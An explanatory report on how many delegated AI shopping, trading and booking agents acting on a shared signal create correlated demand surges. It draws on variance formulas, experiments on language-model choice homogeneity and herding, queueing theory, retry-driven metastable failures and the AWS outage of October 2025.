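# Correlated demand surges when many AI agents act on the same signal

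## What a correlated surge is and when it does harm

AI agents now shop, book, trade and move money for individual people, and many of them may take the same action at nearly the same moment. Demand that would have been spread over hours then arrives all at once, and the system that receives it, such as a ticketing site, stock market or bank, may fail.

Suppose that in the week before concert tickets go on sale, 10,000 fans each give a shopping agent roughly the same instruction, to buy a ticket as soon as possible. When the sale opens, 10,000 purchase attempts reach the site within a second or so. Human buyers would have arrived over several minutes, because some were late, some were on the phone and some mistyped a card number. Every agent did exactly what its user wanted. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, make the general point that good behaviour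 by each component does not always produce good behaviour by the whole.

The payment technology for this scenario already exists. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (April 2026) describes a new version of AP2, a shared standard for purchases by AI agents. The announcement's example is an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. In AP2, a signed digital record holds the conditions under which the agent may buy while the user is away. The FIDO Alliance, the industry association that has taken over the standard, presents these unattended payments as a tool for when speed or timing is critical. Some online retailers accept such agents, but others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

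A *delegated agent* is an AI system that a user has authorised to act for them, for example to buy, book, trade or transfer money. A *signal* is any event or piece of information that many agents receive and act on, such as a price, a headline or an opening time. A *correlated surge* is a burst of demand far above the average, caused by many agents taking the same action at nearly the same time.

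### Five sources of sameness

Agents can act alike from at least five causes. The cause matters because fixing one may not fix the others.

The agents may have *the same information*. If every trading agent reads one newswire, a single headline reaches all of them, whether it is true or false. How the information is presented may also matter. In the experiments of *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), changing how agents read a shared state changed the collective state they produced, but the experiments did not settle whether changing only the presentation, and not the information, would be enough to cause this.

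Agents may run on *the same model*. Two agents built on one language model can weigh a situation in much the same way even when different users give them different instructions, because the same training shaped both.

The agents may follow *the same fixed rule*, which takes no intelligence. Amazon's shopping assistant, for example, accepts instructions such as buying a T-shirt when it costs $15 or less. It checks prices regularly and completes the purchase once the price reaches the target. If 5,000 customers have all picked $15, a price cut from $16 to $15 sets off all 5,000 purchases without any further decision by the language model behind the assistant.

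They may act on *the same clock*, as the concert agents do and as agents that restock pet food on the first of every month would. Agents on the same clock may have nothing else in common. Different models that buy different goods for different reasons can still all send payments through one network at midnight.

Lastly, they may *watch one another*. This is *herding*, which means following what others do instead of using one's own information. An agent that buys a toaster because the toaster is climbing the bestseller list is herding. Hiding the list removes the effect, whereas the concert agents, which never looked at one another, would still arrive together. Todd Phillips used "herding" more broadly, for any near-identical reaction by agents with similar algorithms and training data. His 2024 brief for the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, warned that AI agents might set off bank runs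 and sudden market crashes. The narrower meaning is more useful here because hiding what other agents do can stop herding but cannot stop agents with a shared model from acting alike.

Real cases mix these sources, which can be hard to separate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran a driving game in which 50 agents received no public report, only a record of their own recent journeys. Almost every agent still changed roads every morning. The agents all ran on one model, and each traffic jam gave large groups of them the same bad experience on the same day.

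### How far demand swings

The size of the problem depends on the *pairwise correlation* r, which measures how closely two agents' actions move together. When r = 0, one agent's action doesn't help predict another's, and when r = 1, either all agents act or none do.

Suppose there are N agents, and on any given occasion each acts with probability p. Average demand is Np, whatever the value of r. The spread around that average is another matter. The variance of one agent's yes-or-no action is p(1−p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, and there are N(N−1) such pairs, each with covariance r p(1−p). Adding up gives

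Variance of total demand = N p(1−p) [1 + (N−1) r]

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive this expression for AI agents that draw on a supply of fixed capacity. The expression is alarming because it multiplies r by (N−1), so a correlation too small to notice between two agents is scaled up by roughly the size of the whole population.

With N = 10,000 and p = 0.1, average demand is 1,000. If the agents are independent, the variance is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 900 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 30. An operator who can serve 1,100 requests at once will fall short on fewer than one occasion in a thousand. If r is instead 0.05, which most people would regard as a very weak link, the bracket becomes 1 + 9,999 × 0.05, or about 501, and the standard deviation rises to about 671. The average is still 1,000, so an operator who plans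 by averages won't notice the added risk until demand exceeds capacity.

There is a more intuitive way to express the same thing. Ask how many fully independent agents would produce an average action that varies as much as the average of the real population. With n independent agents, the variance of the share that acts is p(1−p)/n. In the real population it is p(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]/N. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of independent deciders*:

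n = N / [1 + (N−1) r]

For the 10,000 agents with r = 0.05, demand swings as much, relative to its average, as if about 20 people were each deciding independently for a block of 500.

| Pairwise correlation r | Standard deviation of demand (average 1,000) | Effective number of independent deciders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 99 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 301 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 671 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1,342 | 5 |
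| 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

Adding agents raises the effective number of independent agents only up to a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation between agents. With r = 0.05, a hundred agents count as about 17 independent ones, and ten thousand or a million count as just under 20. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of an average into a term that shrinks as the population grows and a term proportional to the correlation that does not shrink, which it calls a floor.

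The formula predates AI agents. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes it from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where ten interviews in one household give less information than ten interviews with strangers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the factor 1 + (N−1)r in voting theory to papers by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. AI models also show the effect. In Kohli's tests, nine models used to judge text were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, though judging text is quite different from buying tickets.

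The correlation r describes how agents act, and agents with identical designs can still act independently. Ten thousand copies of one program have r = 0 if each decides by tossing its own coin. Mori and Johnson stress that a shared random policy is safe as long as the coins are separate, and that problems arise when agents apply similar deterministic reasoning to the same history.

The value of r also doesn't determine the shape of the surges. Suppose the agents' shared probability of acting varies smoothly between occasions, which statisticians often model with a beta distribution. With an average of 1,000 and r = 0.05, demand then exceeds 2,000 on about 9% of occasions. Suppose instead that the agents decide independently on 95% of occasions, and on the other 5% all copy a single coin that comes up "act" one time in ten. The average, r and the standard deviation of 671 are unchanged, but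 demand exceeds 2,000 on only one occasion in 200, when all 10,000 agents act. An operator who has measured only r can't tell whether to prepare for frequent smaller surges or rare ones that involve every agent.

The source of the correlation r also matters. Ross and colleagues divide the part of a trading agent's behaviour that the gap between price and true value does not explain into three components: one shared by agents on the same family of models, one shared by all agents because they face the same environment, and noise specific to each agent. Mixing model families weakens only the first. Suppose two agents on the same family have a correlation of 0.25, and two agents on different families have a correlation of 0.10 because they read the same news. A large population on one family then counts as 4 independent deciders. The same population spread evenly over five families counts as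 nearly 8, and adding more families cannot raise the number above 10.

### What turns sameness into harm

A correlated surge is not harmful in itself. If a manufacturer recalls a contaminated baby formula and 10,000 agents cancel their standing orders within the minute, r is close to 1 and the outcome is good. The variance formula has no term for whether the action is right. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as language-model traders with an accurate signal replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When all the agents read the same false commentary, the market did worse than it would have with only the random traders.

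A surge itself does harm only when agents demand something in limited supply or with limited capacity, and usually only when the demand arrives quickly. If there is enough for everyone, even agreement on a poor signal is harmless to others. Ten thousand agents can all download the same bad film, for example, without affecting anyone else.

Sometimes the limit is capacity, such as seats, appointment slots, road space or requests per second. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes AI-equipped devices competing for charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority, and notes that an overload can delay or lose critical alerts. If demand exceeds a service's capacity by 700 requests one day, 700 requests fail or are delayed, and unused capacity for 700 requests the next day does not help the users affected.

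In markets the limit is *liquidity*, the amount that traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. *Price impact* is how far the price moves for each unit of net buying or selling. In the model of Ross and colleagues, the price changes each round by an impact parameter multiplied by net buying per agent. Suppose the parameter is $10 and 10,000 agents each buy or sell one share with equal probability. If they choose independently, buying and selling nearly cancel, and the price typically moves by about 10 cents. With r = 0.05, it typically moves by about $2.24. In a market ten times as deep, where the parameter is $1, the same correlated orders typically move the price by about 22 cents, too little for most people to call it a crisis.

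The harm also depends on how quickly the orders arrive. Ten thousand orders spread over an hour come to fewer than three a second, but the same orders in one second may bring down a site that could easily handle the slower rate. Google's checkout for shoppers who track a price happens to slow orders down. When the price falls to the target, the user receives a notification, reviews the purchase and taps a button, and people do this at different times. A fully automatic agent removes that delay, and with it the time in which a seller could add servers, a trader could step in to buy, or a supervisor could notice a problem.

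### Congestion problems and run problems

What happens after the surge begins depends on whether company makes an action worse or better for the one who takes it.

In a *congestion problem*, such as choosing a road to work, an action becomes less attractive as more agents take it. In the game of Ezaki and colleagues, a trip on either of two roads takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly, and close to 100 on a road that nearly everybody has chosen. A driver on the full road would gain by leaving it, so self-interest gives drivers a reason to spread out. When this goes wrong, it is usually because they all switch at once and the jam moves to the other road. Making the agents differ, by chance or by design, would remove most of the problem, since nobody gains from being in the crowd.

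In a *run problem*, an action becomes more attractive the more others take it, so self-interest adds to the crowd. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each, keeps $20,000 in cash and has lent out the rest. If five people withdraw, it can pay them and carry on. But a depositor who expects more than twenty others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw before them, even if the loans are sound. The theory of bank runs starts from that fact. Differences between agents can slow a run but don't solve the problem, because each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors another reason to follow. The variance formula treats p and r as fixed, so it describes a single moment of a run fairly well but the whole run poorly, since p rises as the run goes on.

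The concert has elements of both. Each extra buyer lowers any one agent's chance of getting a ticket, which is a reason to stay away, but also makes it more urgent for the agents that do take part to act a fraction of a second before the rest.

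## How alike the choices of language-model agents are

Even a small correlation between agents' choices produces large swings in demand, so it matters how large the correlation is. The best evidence comes from experiments that gave many models the same decision and compared their answers. The decisions concerned shares, staplers, restaurants and songs, and the results seem to conflict at first.

### Trading decisions with the justified part removed

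Two competent traders should often agree. If a share costs $100 and both have good reason to think it is worth $120, both will buy. Ross and colleagues tested whether language models agree more than competence alone would explain. They gave 7 models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each model five times on every scenario and averaged the five answers.

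They then fitted a straight line for each model that predicts its order from the gap between price and value. Suppose one model's line predicts an order of 10 shares at a gap of $20, but the model orders only 6 in a scenario with gloomy analysts. Its *residual*, the part of the order that the line does not explain, is −4. If a second model's line predicts 14 shares in the same scenario and it orders 11, its residual is −3. The correlation between the two models' residuals measures how closely their departures from their own lines match across scenarios. Because each model has its own line, two models can be alike in this sense even if one usually places larger orders than the other.

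Ross and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of the seven models to test whether the correlation between two models' residuals depended on their average capability and on whether the same company had made both. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and separately with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Neither measures trading skill. More capable pairs had more strongly correlated residuals on both measures, but sharing a provider was not a significant predictor. Together, the two factors accounted for 48% of the variation between pairs with the Arena ratings and 58% with MMLU-Pro.

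Ross and colleagues conclude from this that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of similar choices, but they have too little data to support that. Their appendix lists eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to rule out a moderate company effect. Each model also belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so the 21 correlations carry less information than 21 independent measurements would. The link with capability looks stronger, but it is also based on seven models, most of them small and cheap.

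Ross and colleagues measured how much variance remains however many models are averaged. The residuals of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging could reduce this only to 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between models' residuals, so the average of even an unlimited number of such models would vary about as much as the average of two independent ones.

The correlation between orders in a surge could be higher or lower than 0.48. It may be higher because a surge includes the justified part of each decision, which the residuals leave out. If 10,000 agents all correctly see a bargain, the broker's servers must still handle 10,000 buy orders. But averaging five runs removes much of the randomness of a single run, and a user's agent normally decides once, so actual orders may be less correlated than the averages. The residuals also include sensible reactions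 to the price trend or to analysts, so they aren't entirely mistakes.

Language models also make the same mistakes in tests outside trading. Ross and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Kim and colleagues traced the agreement partly to shared architectures, which is another reason not to dismiss similarity within model families based on only three pairs. Also in 2025, Goel and colleagues found that such agreement grows with capability, as it did in the trading panel.

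An average over 64 scenarios can also hide the scenarios that matter most. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, distinguish two ways trading agents can be alike. They can make the same forecasts, or they can encode the state of the market in the same internal features. In their model, a forecast is a weighted sum of features. Two agents with the same features but different weights can make different forecasts on ordinary days and still miss the same warning sign, because neither has a feature for it. Qiu and Han argue that such agents may lose much of their apparent diversity under stress. Their argument is mathematical and includes no measurements of language models, but it is a reason to distrust a low correlation measured only in calm conditions.

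### What random sampling does

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and then repeats the process for the word after that. Two runs with an identical prompt draw separately from the same probabilities, like two throws of one loaded die, so they can produce different answers. If an agent reasons at length before it acts, its probability of taking a given action is the share of all such runs that would end in that action.

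Suppose 10,000 agents run on one model with the same prompt, and each must either buy or stay out. If the probability of buying is 0.5, about 5,000 buy, with a standard deviation of 50. If the probability is 0.98, about 9,800 buy and only 200 stay out, with a standard deviation of 14. The choices are sampled independently in both cases, but sampling produces little variety when the model gives one option a probability near 1.

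A fixed probability, even a high one, gives the seller a predictable number of orders. The trouble starts when a signal moves the probability for every agent at once. Call the shared probability P and its average over many occasions p. Once P is given, the draws are independent, so any covariance between two agents must come from movements in P. The covariance equals the variance of P, and dividing by the variance of one agent's action gives the pairwise correlation:

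r = Var(P) / [p(1−p)]

If P is 0.4 on half of all days and 0.6 on the other half, r is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. If P alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, r is 0.64. If P alternates between 0.02 and 0.98, r is about 0.92, and demand from the 10,000 agents jumps between roughly 200 and 9,800. So as a model's answers become more decisive, its copies' choices become more correlated, unless its decision never changes.

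Developers can adjust the randomness of a model's choices through a setting called *temperature*. In a single choice between two actions, a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 1, a probability of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. At T = 2, the odds drop to 7 to 1, and one agent in eight takes the less likely action. Temperatures below 1 make the likelier action even more likely, and at zero the model always takes it. Raising the temperature is a poor way to reduce crowding, because the agents that act differently take the action the model rated as worse for their users. It also doesn't spread the agents out in time, so if they all start at ten o'clock and half of them decide to buy, their orders still arrive together.

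### What shopping agents pick

Users' preferences can vary more in shopping than in trading. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested what agents choose when users don't state their preferences. They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, with listings taken from Amazon. It covered eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. The prompt told the agent to choose a good product for a typical person. The researchers shuffled the products' positions between trials and defined a product's market share as the share of trials in which the agent picked it.

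Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. If all eight products were equally popular, each would have a share of 12.5%. Among the staplers, the Amazon Basics and Arrow products never sold. In a December 2025 revision, Allouah and colleagues call this pattern "choice homogeneity," meaning that agents often concentrate demand on a few products and ignore others.

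If 45% of agents buy the same watch every week, demand is concentrated but steady, and the watch's maker can plan for it. Demand surges when something makes all the agents more likely to pick the same product at the same time. In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues tested several changes that could do this. They randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and badges, then estimated how each one changed the odds that an agent would pick a product. The table applies their estimates to a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

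| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Product moves from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Average rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

If 10,000 shoppers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding an "Overall Pick" badge to a product would raise its expected orders from 1,000 to 4,260, with no change to the product itself.

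These effects had the same direction across models but differed in size, except for horizontal position, where the direction differed too. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. A mixture of models would therefore spread demand across columns, since no column was favoured by all of them. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. Telling them also to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some position effect remained. The position effects also persisted when the agents received a plain data list with no page layout.

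Model updates can act as a signal. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially between products, and the preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top row, even though the catalogue and prompt were unchanged. A provider that moves all its users to a new version on one day could therefore set off a surge that sellers could not explain from the news. Sellers can cause smaller shifts deliberately. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite the description of one product in each category, without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 percentage points among Gemini agents.

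*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, message them and pay for an order, while businesses' agents reply with offers. Every model tested strongly preferred the first offer it received. The models chose that offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time under some conditions. If one restaurant's software replies a second faster than everyone else's, that restaurant could receive nearly all the orders, which may be more than its kitchen can cook.

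The order of search results, by contrast, made little difference to the leading models in this market. GPT-4.1 chose almost evenly among three identical businesses regardless of their position in the list, although it clearly preferred the first column in the mock shop. This is probably because an agent in the shop reads one page and buys, while an agent in the marketplace uses search results only to find businesses it might talk to, and decides later, when offers arrive. An operator therefore can't assume that a model's bias in one setting will appear in another.

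Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran further consumer-choice experiments and found that agents' choices were strongly biased and shifted predictably. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that demand from agents may be more uniform than demand from humans. But Allouah and colleagues did not test human shoppers in their shop, and they point out that people also favour high positions and endorsed products. Their agents' average price sensitivity was close to published estimates for human buyers. The typical-person prompt also removes the differences in taste that real users would bring. The experiments show that one badge or one update can shift the choices of a whole population of agents, but they don't show how much more alike those choices are than people's.

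### Whether agents follow one another

In the cases discussed so far, each agent decided without seeing what the others did. Agents can herd only if they have that information, and two experiments that provided it led to seemingly opposite conclusions.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals in London. Traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone sees the earlier trades, and the price moves after each one. Before seeing their signal, traders say what they would do for each colour. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, while one who would buy on either colour after a run of purchases is herding.

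Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In the basic version, where following the signal is always best, the models followed it fully in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a second version, the price reacts too slowly to trades, so copying earlier traders is sometimes profitable. In that version, the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never herded in either version, and when they ignored a signal, they traded against the crowd.

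This restraint came partly from a mistake. In one round of the second version, four purchases and one sale had left the price at about 62. A trader who interpreted those trades correctly would value the asset at 96 after a white signal and 83 after a blue one, and would buy either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its signal, calculated values of 70 and 30, and planned to sell on blue. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions and their average profit roughly quadrupled. A financial firm that tuned its agents for profit might also make them herd more.

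Hansen and Lee suggest that agents which rely on private information could make markets less correlated, but this depends on the information being private. In the experiment, an agent that always follows its signal buys with probability 0.7 when the asset is worth 100 and 0.3 when it is worth nothing. The formula for r gives a correlation of 0.04/0.25, or 0.16. If all the agents received and followed the same signal, the correlation would be 1.

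In another variation, Hansen and Lee changed the colours so that red was the good signal and green the bad one, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. A population of agents running on the older model would all have made the same mistake, despite the randomness of sampling. In a later version of the paper with the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) also tested temperature. In the slow-price version of the experiment, the models followed their signals in about 97% of decisions at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and in 88% at 1.0. Personality profiles, such as a professional trader or a human driven by greed and fear, changed how often agents followed their signals, but none produced herding in the basic version.

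The contrary result comes from experiments on song choice. In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which thousands of people chose among 48 unknown songs. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song, and in those groups the hits were bigger and harder to predict. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs, which the agents knew only by their titles and lyrics. Each agent looked at all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

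For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran one population of 1,440 agents that saw no recommendation counts and sixteen separate populations of 720 agents that did. Eight of the sixteen saw the songs in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended songs at the top. All counts started at zero and rose as agents made recommendations, so any early lead came from the population's own recommendations.

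Two random halves of the agents produced almost the same market shares when they saw no counts, but when agents saw counts, different songs became the most popular in identical populations. Hashemi and colleagues found that, with songs in random order, counts moved the shares on average about nine times as far from the no-count shares as in the human experiment. With popular songs first, the shares moved four times as far as in the human experiment. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the ranked lists predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. Human crowds partly recovered from bad starts, as later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones had in 15 of 16 groups. The model populations did not consistently recover in this way.

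Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with humans is loose. People listened to the music and chose how many songs to try, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. The comparison between agents with and without counts is much better controlled, since the songs and procedures were the same. Adding counts shifted the results for all 13 models.

### Why both herding results can stand

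Price does not seem to explain the difference. Each purchase makes an asset more expensive for the next buyer, while a recommendation does not. But Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed fixed at 50, so copying earlier buyers did not mean paying more, and the models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time. Herding would have been the better choice in about a third of those decisions.

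A more likely explanation is the difference in what the agents knew for themselves. Each trader received a signal with a stated accuracy of 70%, and most of the models calculated an expected value directly from it. An agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar song titles had almost nothing to go on. The only number beside each title was its recommendation count, so even a careful person might start with the popular songs.

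The two teams also defined herding differently. Hansen and Lee recorded it only when an agent would take the majority's side whatever its own signal. If popularity raised the chance that an agent picks a certain song from 10% to 15%, the agent would still be using its own judgement, and Hansen and Lee's test would probably miss the change. But each extra recommendation makes the next one a little more likely, and over 720 turns these small effects can add up to a large shift towards one song. A trading round lasted only eight turns. The two studies also had no model in common, so model differences may explain some of the gap.

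The music experiment is probably the closer comparison for a ticket or shopping agent when the user gives vague instructions and the site displays a bestseller list. An agent with a precise order, such as a particular seat below a particular price, is more like the trader with a private signal.

Capability had opposite effects in the two settings where researchers measured it. In the music experiment, models with higher scores on a general intelligence index were less easily swayed. When popular songs came first, GPT-5's choices shifted about as much as the human crowd's, while those of the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as much. In the trading panel of Ross and colleagues, more capable models were more alike. These findings are compatible because the panel gave each model the same facts and never showed it another model's choice. A more capable model may be less influenced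 by a popularity count and also more likely to reach the same conclusion as other capable models from the same news. If so, hiding bestseller lists will do less to prevent surges as agents improve, and the information they all read will matter more.

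## Computer services when all clients call at once

Computer services are the simplest case of a correlated surge, because nobody has to choose strategically. Agents send requests, the service answers them in turn, and the outcome depends on when the requests arrive.

The mathematics for this is *queueing theory*, the study of waiting lines. The *arrival rate* a is the average number of requests that come in per second, and the *service rate* m is the number that the service can handle per second. Their ratio a/m is the *utilisation*, the share of the time that the service is busy. In the simplest textbook model, requests arrive at random moments, independently of one another, and the time needed to handle each one also varies at random, following an exponential distribution. As long as a is below m, the average time a request spends waiting and being handled is

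Mean time in the system = 1/(m − a)

For example, a booking service might handle 100 requests a second and receive one request from each of 10,000 agents. If the requests arrive at random over 200 seconds, the arrival rate a is 50 a second and the mean response time is 1/50 of a second, or 20 milliseconds. If they all arrive together, the service needs 100 seconds to handle them. The last agent served waits 100 seconds and the average agent about 50, which is 2,500 times as long as when the requests were spread out.

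In this formula, the mean time rises sharply as spare capacity shrinks, from 100 milliseconds at 90 requests a second to one second at 99.

Most real traffic lies between perfectly random and perfectly simultaneous. One way to model this is with batches of b requests that arrive at random moments. The mean time is (b + 1)/2 times as long as for single requests, because each request waits behind others in its own batch and behind whatever earlier batches left unfinished. The average load is 50 requests a second in every row of this table.

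| Requests per batch | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 0.11 seconds |
| 100 | 1.01 seconds |
| 500 | 5.01 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10.01 seconds |

With a pairwise correlation of 0.05, total demand from 10,000 agents varies about as much as if the agents formed 20 independent blocks of 500, with all the agents in a block acting together. If each block's requests also arrive at the same time, the table's row for 500 applies, and the mean response time rises from 20 milliseconds to 5 seconds.

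In every row, the service looks half idle to an operator who checks only average load. Traffic spikes are often so short that aggregated figures hide them, according to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide by Amazon's engineers in the Amazon Builders' Library. The guide recommends watching the load second by second.

### How retries keep a service down

The 50-second average holds only if agents keep waiting until they get an answer, and most software doesn't. A client program normally sets a *timeout*, the longest it will wait for an answer, and sends the request again when the timeout expires. These *retries* work well when failures are rare and brief, but when the cause is overload, they add work to a server that already has too much. The Amazon guide calls retries "selfish" because each client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success.

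Suppose every agent in the booking example times out after 10 seconds and makes at most three attempts. The service handles requests in order of arrival and can't detect when a sender has given up.

1. At ten o'clock, 10,000 requests arrive. In the first 10 seconds the service answers 1,000 of them.
2. The other 9,000 agents time out together and send their requests again. Their first requests are still in the queue, which now holds 18,000.
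3. For the next 10 seconds the service works at full speed on requests whose senders have stopped listening. The 9,000 agents time out again and make their third attempt.
4. At 30 seconds the agents give up. The service has handled 3,000 requests, only 1,000 of them to any purpose, and it still has 25,000 in the queue.

Some of that wasted work may do damage. If an abandoned request still books a seat, an agent that tried three times could end up with three seats. The Amazon guide therefore advises designers to make such requests *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect.

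Ordinary customers also arrive, at 50 a second, which the service could easily handle before the surge. Now they join the back of the queue, time out, and also make three attempts each. The service then receives 150 requests a second, more than it can handle, so the queue keeps growing and the service stays down long after the 10,000 agents have left. If only 30 ordinary customers arrived each second, the load with retries would be 90 requests a second and the queue would shrink, but recovery would still take more than 40 minutes.

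Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, a loss of throughput that persists after the shock that caused it has gone (Haeberlen 2025, *Modeling Metastability*). The idea comes from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues 2021), which reviewed a decade of experience with very large computer systems. It found that these failures had caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies, and could do so without any software bug or broken hardware. The root cause was often a feature, like retries, meant to make the system more efficient or more reliable.

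Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures in depth, at organisations from the largest cloud companies to small firms. Companies choose which incidents to write up, so the study is better evidence that the problem is widespread than of how often it happens.

Retries multiply when one service calls another. In the Amazon guide's example, a request passes through five layers of software, each of which makes three attempts. A failing database at the bottom can then receive 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 times its normal load. A language-model agent can add another layer of retries that nobody planned. An agent that gets an error message may try again without any record that the software beneath it has already tried three times.

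In the booking example, the service is at risk when ordinary traffic multiplied by the number of attempts exceeds capacity. The risk is harder to identify in real systems, which have many more components. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulators to predict the conditions under which a given service could get stuck in this way.

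### Amazon's outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows how long recovery can take after the original fault is fixed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two automated processes interfered with each other at 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and erased the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. Engineers had restored the address by 2:25 AM, a little over two and a half hours later, but services had not fully recovered.

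But the fault had also disrupted EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management system holds a *lease* on each physical machine and has to renew it every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the fault the leases gradually expired, and EC2 cannot place new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB recovered, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the system queued further attempts. It stopped making progress, a state AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

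AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM its engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected management servers, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

The next backlog was in the network settings that new virtual servers need. So many updates had piled up that the settings arrived late from 6:21 AM until 10:36 AM. A separate system that checks server health tested some of the new servers before their settings had arrived, removed them as faulty, and put them back when they passed the next test. This switching overloaded the checking system too. EC2 did not return to normal until 1:50 PM, more than 11 hours after the original fault was repaired.

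The clients that overloaded the management system were Amazon's own machines, which all needed the same thing because they had all lost it in the same few hours. AI agents had no part in the outage, and AWS does not blame its customers' retries. The initial trigger was an ordinary software bug, and what happened after 2:25 AM fits the idea of a metastable failure much better than the trigger does.

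Discarding queued work was an important part of the recovery. Likewise, if the booking service's operator deleted the 25,000 stale requests at the 30-second mark, ordinary customers would have normal service again within half a minute. AWS now plans to limit incoming work in one of the affected EC2 systems based on queue length, so that the limit takes effect before engineers have to step in.

### Random delays

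Clients commonly make retries less harmful through *exponential backoff*, doubling their waiting time after each failure, up to a maximum. This reduces the number of retries but does not separate clients that failed together. *Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*, from the database software company Redisson, gives the example of 500 copies of one program that all time out at once. All 500 retry after 1 second, again at 3 seconds and again at 7, so the waves get further apart but stay the same size.

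*Jitter*, a random delay, breaks up the waves. The best-known version is *full jitter*:

delay = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^attempt))

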